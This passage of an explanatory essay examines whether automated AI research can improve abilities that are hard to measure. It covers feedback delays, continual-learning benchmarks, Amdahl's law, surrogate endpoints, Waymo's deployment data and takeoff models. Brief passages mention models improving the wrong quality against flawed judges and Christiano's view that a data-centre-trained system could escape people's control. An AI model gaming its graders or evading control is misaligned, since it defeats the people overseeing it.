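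The benchmarks suggest that this gap is real. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broad measures of capability, the ECI and MCI. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token immediately, while benchmarks often let it reason for thousands of tokens before answering. A model could therefore become much better at prediction and still gain less on difficult problems than another model that benefits more from long reasoning.

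## Could automated research improve abilities that nobody can measure well?

An agent trying to lower a model's loss can measure whether each change worked. There is no comparable measure for a team trying to improve the model's strategic advice, and adding even a million automated researchers would not provide one.

### The case against improving what nobody can measure

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) is a critique of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Newman wrote that if people struggle to evaluate a model's work on subjective tasks, it isn't clear how a research organisation could improve that work rapidly, however much of its research AI does. In the comments, Newman added that if AI systems are bad at evaluating business plans, it might be hard to train them to run a business better without relying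 on people's judgement.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of those problems, and that for most skills the supply exists only in the outside world. Suppose an automated researcher invents a training method and tests whether it makes the next model better at winning elections. The researcher can only measure the model's score on some test of electioneering, and that score could rise without the model winning any more votes. Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet. For example, customers don't react to a new product until someone offers it to them.

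The claim does not always hold. Pretraining has made models better at thousands of tasks that no developer measured, and in Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on maths alone improved conversation. Reed argues that such untargeted gains are becoming rarer. Larger models used to bring many new abilities at once, whereas developers now build training environments for one skill at a time. One company that builds these environments says each takes an engineer about a week and is meant to fix a single failure seen in a leading model.

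So an ability can improve without being measured, but researchers can't direct the improvement because they can't tell which of their changes helped or when it has stopped.

### How bad can a measurement be?

People can evaluate most abilities at least slightly better than chance, and a weak measurement may be enough if researchers can repeat it often. Suppose that a new training method makes a model's business plans better than the old model's in 55% of cases. Graders compare pairs of plans, and each grader picks the better plan with probability a. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculation about cues, the number of comparisons needed to detect the improvement is about

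n = (28 / (2a − 1))².

| How often graders pick the better plan | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 784 |
| 90% | 1,225 |
| 75% | 3,136 |
| 60% | 19,600 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

If graders are right 60% of the time, the team needs 25 times as many comparisons as it would with perfect graders. The best model agreed with experienced researchers about AI safety proposals 60% of the time. The extra comparisons are affordable if the graders are AI systems. If the graders are executives who spend an hour on each pair, testing one change takes about ten years of full-time work.

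The calculation assumes that graders' mistakes are random. If the graders share a preference for long plans, more comparisons will only make the team more confident that long plans are better. Automated research could then quickly improve the wrong quality, as happened when models were trained against flawed judges.

### Replies from coding and from the written record

Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's authors, replied that coding is less of a special case than it seems. Newman quotes the reply in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. A program can test finished code in seconds, but if a project takes a person months, nobody can easily check intermediate steps, such as a design decision in the second week. Large projects also tend to start with vague goals. An AI system that could complete such projects would have overcome much of what makes other hard-to-check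 work difficult, and Lifland expected AI to automate these fuzzier skills soon after coding.

This reply is good where feedback is late or rare, but weaker where feedback is noisy or people dispute the standard, because even a long software project usually ends with a program that works or doesn't. The evidence since then is somewhat against Lifland's forecast. Time horizons for software have grown rapidly, while METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. But the forecast was about projects that take months, and most of the evidence that models are reliable comes from much shorter ones.

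Coding agents have also become fairly good at things that tests don't measure, such as choosing clear names and organising a program so that other people can follow it. If these skills improved alongside the tested ones, judgement might also improve alongside tested skills in other fields. But the untested coding skills still lag behind. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that AI writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, but that developers must check it line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work.

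It is also unclear how models learned the skills that tests don't measure. They have read a lot of well-organised code, and human raters may have rewarded clarity. Tests probably helped indirectly, because badly organised programs tend to break when someone changes them. Strategy also has plenty of written examples and people willing to rate it, but it has no equivalent tests.

Another reply is that existing text contains most of what a model needs. One commenter on Newman's post argued that AI researchers don't have to be great novelists to build a model that writes better fiction than any person, because the model can learn from the vast amount of writing on the internet. Another suggested that models could learn research taste from researchers' logs and from interviews with them.

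Reed objects that most text about work describes the work without recording it. Models are trained on plenty of advice about the card game Dominion and can write persuasive advice themselves, but this doesn't make them good at winning. Training on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. The objection doesn't apply to fiction, where the finished text is the work. It only partly applies to philosophy, where the text contains the whole argument but no verdict on it. It applies most strongly to strategy and management, because a published plan rarely mentions the options that managers rejected or what they knew when they chose.

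Newman later gave up part of the original argument after the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out a consequence of how AI 2027 defines its "superhuman AI researcher." The system must be at least as good as people at every task that would otherwise hold research back, so no such task can slow research down once it exists. Newman still questioned how soon anyone could build the system, and the follow-up lists progress on tasks without easily verified rewards as one of the two main questions left to resolve.

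### Could better learning make scarce feedback enough?

Researchers could build a model that needs less feedback to learn each skill, instead of measuring every skill. That would require better sample efficiency and continual learning, the ability to improve through experience after training while keeping earlier skills.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner where a biologist mentioned having to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because the biologist's job includes many such tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and people learn them without anyone building a training programme for each.

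Patel sees a contradiction in expecting human-like AI soon while companies spend heavily on teaching models particular skills. In Patel's view, the spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and if they won't, AI that can do most office work is not close. Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years, and thought it very implausible that automated researchers would invent it while lacking a basic ability that children have.

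That last step is doubtful, since people can build machines with abilities they lack themselves, as they did with aeroplanes. An anonymous commenter on the essay argues that automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research, perhaps fitting 5 to 15 years of it into 1 to 3. The commenter adds that even with inefficient models, a company could learn new jobs faster than a person by sending out thousands of copies and pooling their experience. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't teach the models to win wars, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

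The gap in sample efficiency is very large. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is roughly 50,000 to 500,000 times as much. Making models bigger would close little of the gap. A common formula for pretraining loss is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

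where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. If a developer has divided computing power between size and data in the best way, the size term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term completely, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The developer could then manage with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. People must therefore be learning in some other way.

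Patel grants that this inefficiency often doesn't matter commercially, because a company can train a model on a common task once and spread the enormous cost over billions of uses. The inefficiency matters much more for tasks that are rare, new or specific to one workplace.

### How well do current systems learn on the job?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading AI systems improve as they work through a series of related tasks. In one series, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for other goods. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes format, so the system has to discard some of what it has learned.

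A strong model could do well on such tasks without learning anything, so the researchers ran each system both with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without).

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its work in view. With a notepad instead, the same model gained 18.2%, and ACE, a dedicated memory system, gained only 8.6% despite costing the most to run. A common mistake was to keep relying on an early wrong belief even after feedback showed that the answers based on it were wrong. Some of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable, since no learner can use experience it doesn't have yet, but ACE's much smaller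 gain than that of the version with the full history is a poor sign for current methods.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles, including some in finance, healthcare and law. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The agents' parameters stay fixed, so the agents can learn only by keeping notes and reusable procedures. An evaluation agent marks the work against rubrics written by experts. Across 17 systems, giving agents detailed feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the share of assignments they passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks.

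These low scores don't necessarily mean that the agents learned little. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish 24% of tasks and pass about 46% of all assignments, which is close to what the best system achieved. The 5.3 points are weak evidence that the agents did learn, because fixing a mistake that someone has just pointed out is much easier than avoiding it in a later assignment.

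A model can also look for useful experience itself. International Business Times UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a model from Induction Labs that trained on experience it had found itself. It then beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer tasks that researchers had kept out of its training. This suggests that models can choose their own practice, at least where a computer shows immediately whether a command worked.

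### Developing a better learner on checkable tasks

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes a way to develop efficient learning inside a data centre. Researchers would improve a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and a few real-world tasks, and repeat until it worked on all of them. For example, they might improve the method on coding and maths, then test whether it can learn accounting software, a large online game and a government's old computer systems.

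The proposal relies on the difference between a trained model and the method that trained it. AlphaZero's training method works for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess is no use at Go. Likewise, the human brain evolved for life on the savannah, yet people use it to learn string theory. Forethought argues that AI companies should do better than evolution, which did not select brains for their ability to learn modern jobs.

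Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Sutton and Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Making varied practice tasks also requires experts, who are scarce. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the head of a company that builds such tasks warns that going too fast will "just produce slop".

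Researchers could meet part of Reed's objection by making checkable tasks artificially hard to check. They could hide the score while the model learns, delay it, show it only occasionally or add random errors, and then use the true score to see how much the model had learned. TasteVal did something similar by hiding the score on four tasks. Such tasks would be a fair test of learning from late, rare or noisy feedback, but they couldn't imitate a dispute about standards, because the researchers would still have the right answer.

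Even an excellent learner needs feedback, sometimes a lot of it. By the earlier calculation, detecting a cue with a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome takes about 782 cases. Prior knowledge can reduce that number by suggesting which cues to look for, but better use of each case can't remove the luck in the outcomes. Sample efficiency should therefore help most where each case is highly informative, as in driving or using new software. It should help much less in corporate strategy, where each case ends in one result that depends heavily on chance.

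To supply data about real jobs, Forethought suggests having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras, which would produce more than 300 years of experience within four months. These recordings would be a very good way for a model to learn how an accountant closes a month's books. But they would not show any result that took longer than four months to arrive, such as how a strategist's five-year plan turned out.

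### Do people prove that sparse feedback is enough?

People seem to show that a mind can learn hard-to-check work from very little feedback. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* points out that universities train researchers without waiting to see how hundreds of papers by each student turn out. The essay concludes that it must be possible in principle to train an AI system to do good research, though it concedes that universities don't reliably produce good researchers.

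Patel argues that the human genome is too small to contain a trained brain, since it holds about 3 gigabytes while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution more likely gave people a good way of learning than did the learning in advance. If so, people show that a far more efficient learning method than today's exists.

Students also get more feedback than the count of published papers suggests. For example, a supervisor might write that two groups of patients differed in age before the treatment began. The student then knows which step went wrong and why. In RLVR, the model would typically learn only that its answer had failed. People may therefore learn efficiently partly because they get richer feedback, which models can also read. The supervisor's advice is also a form of collective learning, because it draws on earlier researchers' results.

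The larger problem is that this argument relies on the skills people managed to learn. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists have the same kind of efficiently learning brain as weather forecasters, yet decades of work seem to improve their predictions only a little. Human learning therefore proves that sparse feedback is enough for nursing or laboratory science, but not that it is enough for picking shares or forecasting politics years ahead.

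These failures also don't prove that machines would fail. People forget cases and apply what they know inconsistently, and few of them see thousands of outcomes. Superforecasters had mostly lacked scoring, and they became good at short-range political questions once someone asked precise questions and scored their answers.

### Matching experts and surpassing them

It makes a large difference whether the aim is an AI system as good as human experts or a better one.

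Where experts are skilled, a system can match them without waiting for results. Experienced nurses can demonstrate their work, explain the signs they look for and mark a model's answers, and their judgement already reflects the outcomes they have seen. Paying enough nurses to do this would mostly make up for the missing measurement if the goal is to match their skill. Newman's argument has little force here because it was about progress without such help.

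A system can do somewhat better than the experts who taught it, as Goldberg's formulas did just by being consistent. To improve further, it has to learn more accurately how much each cue matters or find new cues, and both depend on learning how cases turned out.

Past that point, expert marking becomes unreliable. If a system and an experienced executive recommend different plans, the system may have made a mistake or seen something the executive missed, and the executive's opinion can't settle which. AlphaZero also played moves that puzzled people, but the result of the game showed whether it had played well.

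Forethought expects progress to slow as training data reaches the level of the best human work, because developers can then no longer improve the data by copying experts. Models would have to produce better examples themselves by thinking for longer. Forethought expects the slowdown to be limited, partly because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. That is often true in maths and programming but not for five-year plans, where the slowdown could be much worse.

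In fields where even the experts never became skilled, matching them is easy but nearly useless. A model that picks shares as well as the average stockbroker has only learned to imitate one. Any real skill would exceed the experts', so no one could teach it by example. To develop it, a model would need useful cues that people have missed and enough results to distinguish those cues from coincidences. The share market provides plenty of results but hardly any useful cues. Long-range political forecasting provides so few clear results that even if a model found a real cue, there would be no way to confirm it.

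## How far can the wait for real-world results be shortened?

In many fields, researchers cannot confirm an idea without waiting for something to happen, such as patients recovering, crops ripening or customers deciding. How much automated research can speed up such a field depends on how much of the research time is spent waiting, and on whether researchers can shorten the wait.

### Amdahl's law

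In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the running time allows. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any series of steps. If a share p of the time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, and nothing else changes,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Suppose a ten-year research programme consists of six years of waiting for results and four years of other work, such as reading, designing experiments and analysing data.

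| Change | Length of programme | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Other work ten times faster | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| Other work instant | 6 years | 1.67 |
| Wait halved, other work unchanged | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Wait halved, other work ten times faster | 3.4 years | 2.94 |

Once the other work is ten times faster, making it instant would save less than five more months. Halving the six-year wait would save three years either way, which is 30% of the original ten-year programme and nearly half of the accelerated one. Shortening the wait therefore matters more as AI speeds up the other work.

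AI can already do some of the other work quickly. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that took hours to do reading, hypothesis generation and data analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, but only a trial can show whether it helps patients.

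Amdahl's law gives the length of one programme but doesn't limit how many a field can run at once. If the four years of other work took almost no time or money, a laboratory could start ten programmes together. Its rate of discovery would rise tenfold, though each discovery would still take six years. But it would need ten times as many patients or instruments, and none of the ten programmes could build on the others' results.

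Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses a model based on 207,000 research sessions to estimate how much AI could raise output in whole fields. If AI did all the non-physical work and budgets stayed the same, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). It would rise only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. With today's AI, the estimated increases are 1.96-fold for computing and 1.41-fold for chemistry.

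Amdahl's law alone would limit the speedup in the laboratory sciences to a factor of 2.5, so the model presumably allows laboratories to move money from desk work to experiments. The model also counts researchers' working hours, which can differ greatly from the time results take. For example, a cell culture may need a week to grow but only an hour of a researcher's work.

### Ideas pile up

If testing limits research, untested ideas should accumulate as AI speeds up the earlier stages. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found signs of this. AI saved the scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages,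 such as experiments and data collection.

These are scientists' impressions, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not assessed the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Quality matters because nothing is lost when poor ideas go untested. If a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year and AI raises its supply from 60 to 120 a year, its backlog will grow by 70 a year instead of 10. But the laboratory will make no more discoveries unless it gets better at choosing which ideas to test.

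Checking AI's output also uses up some of the time saved. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking. The work involved depends on the field. A mathematician reads a proof, but a biologist may have to run a slow experiment, such as making a protein and testing it in living cells.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of the academic ChatGPT users surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. By Amdahl's law, completing those tasks faster can greatly speed up discovery only where they take up most of the total time.

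### Where discovery has already sped up

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries, with most of its data running to early August.

| Field | Example | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Published flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by 5 August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July | Some acceleration, hard to measure |
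| Algorithms | Stockfish, a chess program, has kept improving by about 50 rating points a year | No clear acceleration |

Many of the new security flaws are serious. According to Epoch AI (2026), major organisations published about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity in June, more than three times the monthly record before April. But the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all published flaws. Attackers may take months or years to use a flaw, so its practical importance becomes clear long after the flaw is discovered.

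METR called its evidence from lists of famous mathematical problems weak, since AI had helped solve only three of them.

The result for algorithms is surprising because a program can score a new algorithm quickly and cheaply. If fast feedback were enough, algorithm discovery should have accelerated too. METR's possible explanations include less spending on AI in this area, problems that suit language models less well, and companies keeping their discoveries secret. People also had fast feedback on these problems, so they may already have found most of the easy improvements.

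None of the three fields has to wait for patients or crops. METR notes that results are usually easy to check in fields where progress can be reduced to one number, and that other scientists judge most research on its qualities. Its data therefore show that discovery can accelerate unevenly even where results are easy to check, but they can't show how much slow experiments hold back biology.

### Simulation

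A good simulation replaces some physical tests. Boeing tested about 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981. It tested only about 11 for the 787, because by then engineers could simulate the airflow over most designs.

The 787 also shows how simulation can mislead. In 2009, a load test on a complete airframe revealed more stress where the wings join the body than Boeing's structural models had predicted. The company reinforced the joint, and the first flight slipped by about six months. A simulation works out the consequences of its builders' assumptions, so an error in those assumptions may not show up until someone tests the real thing.

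Engineers have checked the equations for airflow against decades of measurements, but nobody has equations of that quality for a liver or an election. Hall adds that simulating more complex experiments requires more complex models, and that data to train those models are scarce. Simulation is therefore least developed in many of the fields where results take longest to arrive.

### Early indicators

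Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. This worked especially well for imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia. American regulators approved it in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it, because it returned blood counts to normal and reduced the number of cells with the cancer's characteristic genetic fault. A later trial found that about 83% of newly diagnosed patients who started on imatinib were still alive after ten years, and many people would have died if regulators had waited for that result.

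The best-known failure of an early indicator involved heart drugs. People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first confirmed that encainide or flecainide suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then gave some patients the drug and others a placebo. Over an average of ten months, the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs (63 of 755 patients) as on placebo (26 of 743).

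Irregular heartbeats predicted which patients would die, but suppressing them didn't remove the danger, and the drugs added dangers of their own. An indicator can therefore predict an outcome well and still be a poor target. An automated search for drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would have ranked these two drugs highly.

Such indicators fail often enough to matter. In 2019, Gyawali and colleagues reviewed 93 uses of cancer drugs that American regulators had approved early, based on these indicators. Later trials had shown longer survival for only 19. Some trials were unfinished and others did not measure survival well, so some of the other 74 may still be useful.

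Even a fairly good indicator produces many false successes when most candidates don't work. Suppose that 10% of new drugs help patients, and that an indicator improves with 80% of the drugs that help and 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 drugs, 80 that work and 180 that don't will improve the indicator, so only 31% of the apparent successes are real. Using the indicator to choose which drugs get a long trial would triple the success rate in those trials, but using it to replace the trials would mean that more than two-thirds of the approved drugs don't work. The error rate depends on the indicator's proxy validity, or how well it predicts the real outcome, which researchers can measure only by following some patients to the end.

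### More trials at once

If the outcome is rare, testing more people at the same time brings the answer sooner. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in late July 2020 and eventually enrolled about 43,000 participants. By mid-November, 170 of them had developed the disease, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which gave an estimated effectiveness of 95%. With a tenth as many participants and the same infection rate, the companies would have needed about ten times as long to see 170 cases.

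But enrolling more participants could not have shown in November how well the vaccine would work the following spring. Later data from the same trial showed that its effectiveness fell from about 96% in the first two months to 84% after four months.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI systems could speed up recruitment for such trials by searching health records for suitable patients. This would shorten the administrative part of the wait, but not the time a disease takes to develop.

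Parallel tests are also less informative than successive ones, because researchers can't use the result of one to design the next. Suppose a drug has 1,000 possible doses, researchers want the lowest one that works, and each test shows only whether a dose is high enough. Each successive test can halve the remaining range, while nine tests run at once can narrow it only to about a tenth.

| Tests at once | Rounds needed | Total tests | Time if a round takes a year |
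|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 years |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 3 years |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 2 years |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 1 year |

The first few extra tests save the most time. Running nine tests at once instead of one saves seven years, while running 999 instead of 31 saves one year and requires 16 times as many tests in total. Even with 999 tests at once, the wait cannot be shorter than one round.

### Automated laboratories

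Robots can work through the night, which helps when an experiment is limited by people's time. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified each product from its X-ray pattern.

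Other chemists, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, then re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds. They also found serious errors in the automated X-ray analysis, which meant that much of the fast feedback the system received was wrong.

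Automation also covers only some kinds of experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that existing laboratories can mostly automate only some chemistry, that work with animals is much harder, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Automating the care of mice also wouldn't shorten the time they take to age.

### Fewer and better experiments

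Researchers who choose experiments well need fewer of them. A scientist at Google told R&D World that the constraint is already shifting from running experiments to choosing them.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives an example from early drug design. Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 biological targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its designs attached, depending on the set-up, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. To find ten that work, a laboratory would need to make about 29 to 45 designs instead of 67 to 100. The comparison is rough, since typical projects may aim at harder or easier targets.

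A company could misjudge from this saving how soon it will have a drug. A protein that attaches to its target may still be toxic, break down in the body or do nothing for the disease, and each possibility needs further tests. If the six years of waiting in the ten-year programme consisted of three two-year experiments, and better choices made one unnecessary, the total with ten-times-faster work would fall from 6.4 years to 4.4. The two remaining experiments would still take four of those years.

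Using AI to choose experiments can also favor safe ones. Nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. A system that scores well by predicting which experiments will succeed has little incentive to propose one that would probably fail but would teach a great deal if it succeeded. A laboratory that never tests the ideas its system rejects also can't find out which rejections were mistakes.

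### Deployment as a source of feedback

Sometimes the only way to find out whether a system works is to use it. Deployment, which means putting the system to work for real users, can provide many such results if the system records what happens.

Driverless cars are the clearest case. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, spent over a decade developing its system before it opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public (Skorburg, 2026, *Will AI Harm Us?*). It started with safety drivers in parts of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather predictable. By June 2026, its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's analysis found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

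An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would need 20,000 years to cover that distance. The table shows what this means for events of different rarity.

| How often the event happens | Wait for one driver to meet it, on average | Expected number in 270 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 miles | 7 years | 2,700 |
| Once in 1 million miles | 74 years | 270 |
| Once in 10 million miles | 740 years | 27 |
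| Once in 100 million miles | 7,400 years | About 3 |

Most drivers will never encounter an event in the last three rows, but every Waymo car can benefit from each one the fleet encounters. Yet the fleet has only just driven far enough to provide much evidence about deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as the average American driver. Waymo's 270 million miles also cover many versions of the software, so they are weaker evidence about the current one.

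Waymo rarely gets feedback from crashes, but it gets it quickly, because a crash is over in seconds and the car's sensors record it. By contrast, a company whose chatbot drafts a business plan usually doesn't learn how the business did, so having a billion users doesn't automatically give it data on outcomes. It would have to follow up with its customers and wait as long as they do for the results.

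In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed argues that an AI system cut off from the world and improving itself against benchmarks "would only appear to be approaching superintelligence". The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Reed argues that outside AI research and coding, most of the data needed for superhuman ability would have to come from deployment, so those abilities would arrive only as fast as systems could be deployed and data collected. Waymo's history fits this, since driving on real roads turned up cases that its simulators had not. But driving is unusually demanding because errors can kill people, and many office tasks could tolerate a system with far less practice.

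Cotra and Narayanan describe two delays behind Narayanan's speed limit. Developers have to wait for real cases to occur, and people may not want a system to learn on them. The second delay can lengthen the first, because an unreliable system is given little responsible work and so has few chances to learn from it. In a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported that leading companies' agents had become dramatically more accurate over about two years, while their reliability, which includes consistency and recovery from mistakes, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Waymo got around this problem by starting where the driving was easy and a person could take over.

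Cotra replies that carry-over could shorten the wait for real cases. After ten million attempts at video games, a system might learn to be a lawyer from 10,000 real examples instead of 10 million. If 100 law firms each supplied two examples a week, collecting 10,000 would take about a year, and collecting 10 million would take about a thousand years. Cotra offered these figures as a guess at what companies are hoping for, and the experiments on carry-over so far are much too small to confirm a thousandfold saving.

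Another reply is that thousands of copies of a system can do a job at once and pool what they learn. This reply is strong where feedback is rare, because if a useful lesson takes 1,000 sales calls to learn, 1,000 copies can learn it by making one call each.

Running many copies of an AI system that share what they learn helps less where feedback is late. Suppose that mastering a job takes ten rounds of trying something, seeing the result and revising the approach. If each result takes a day, the copies will need ten days. If each takes five years, they will need fifty years, however many copies there are. The copies also start with the same blind spots, so a mistake can spread to thousands of customers before anyone notices. In competitive work, shared lessons may give no one an advantage. Narayanan asks how one copy of an AI system could have an edge in running a company when everyone else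 has access to the same system.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, doubts that a lack of real-world practice would keep such systems weak. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with or controlling it. This is compatible with much of what Reed and Narayanan say, because a system need not be good at everything to be powerful. Finding security flaws, where METR found the sharpest acceleration, requires no deployment. Narayanan's main example of an outside limit is medicine, where trials can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. A system that was very good at hacking would still have to wait for those trials.

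## How do takeoff forecasts treat feedback, and how far does it move them?

Takeoff forecasters build models that turn assumptions about research into dates. Few of these models include feedback explicitly, but all depend on it, because the modellers have to decide what counts as progress and how quickly AI systems learn to make it.

### What counts as takeoff?

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defined takeoff as the time AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Hard-to-check tasks count fully, so if political strategy were the last task AI mastered, takeoff would last until it did.

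In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) instead counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks. AI could pass this test without improving at anything the benchmarks miss. Cotra calls the 25% arbitrary and warns that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

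The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts several milestones.

| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
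| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Tests can measure most of the skill an Automated Coder needs. A Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, and TED-AI needs to outperform experts in strategy, management and other fields where even experts get little feedback.

### Forethought's model of a software explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen after AI systems completely took over AI research, if the number of computer chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

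Forethought illustrates this with a toy example. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two systems need three months to write the next six papers, and four systems then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two systems write the next three in six weeks, and each later doubling also takes 75% as long as the one before. In theory, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

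The model summarises all this in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, while the number of AI researchers has doubled. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2.

Progress speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and stays exponential if r is exactly 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

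| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 months | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 3.3 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 5 months |
| 1.4 | 2 weeks | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 8 days | 2.8 months |

With hardware fixed, Forethought's best guess is that r is between about 0.5 and 2, so the model allows both an explosion and a slowdown. Even with r at 0.7, where progress slows, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

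### What "software" progress measures

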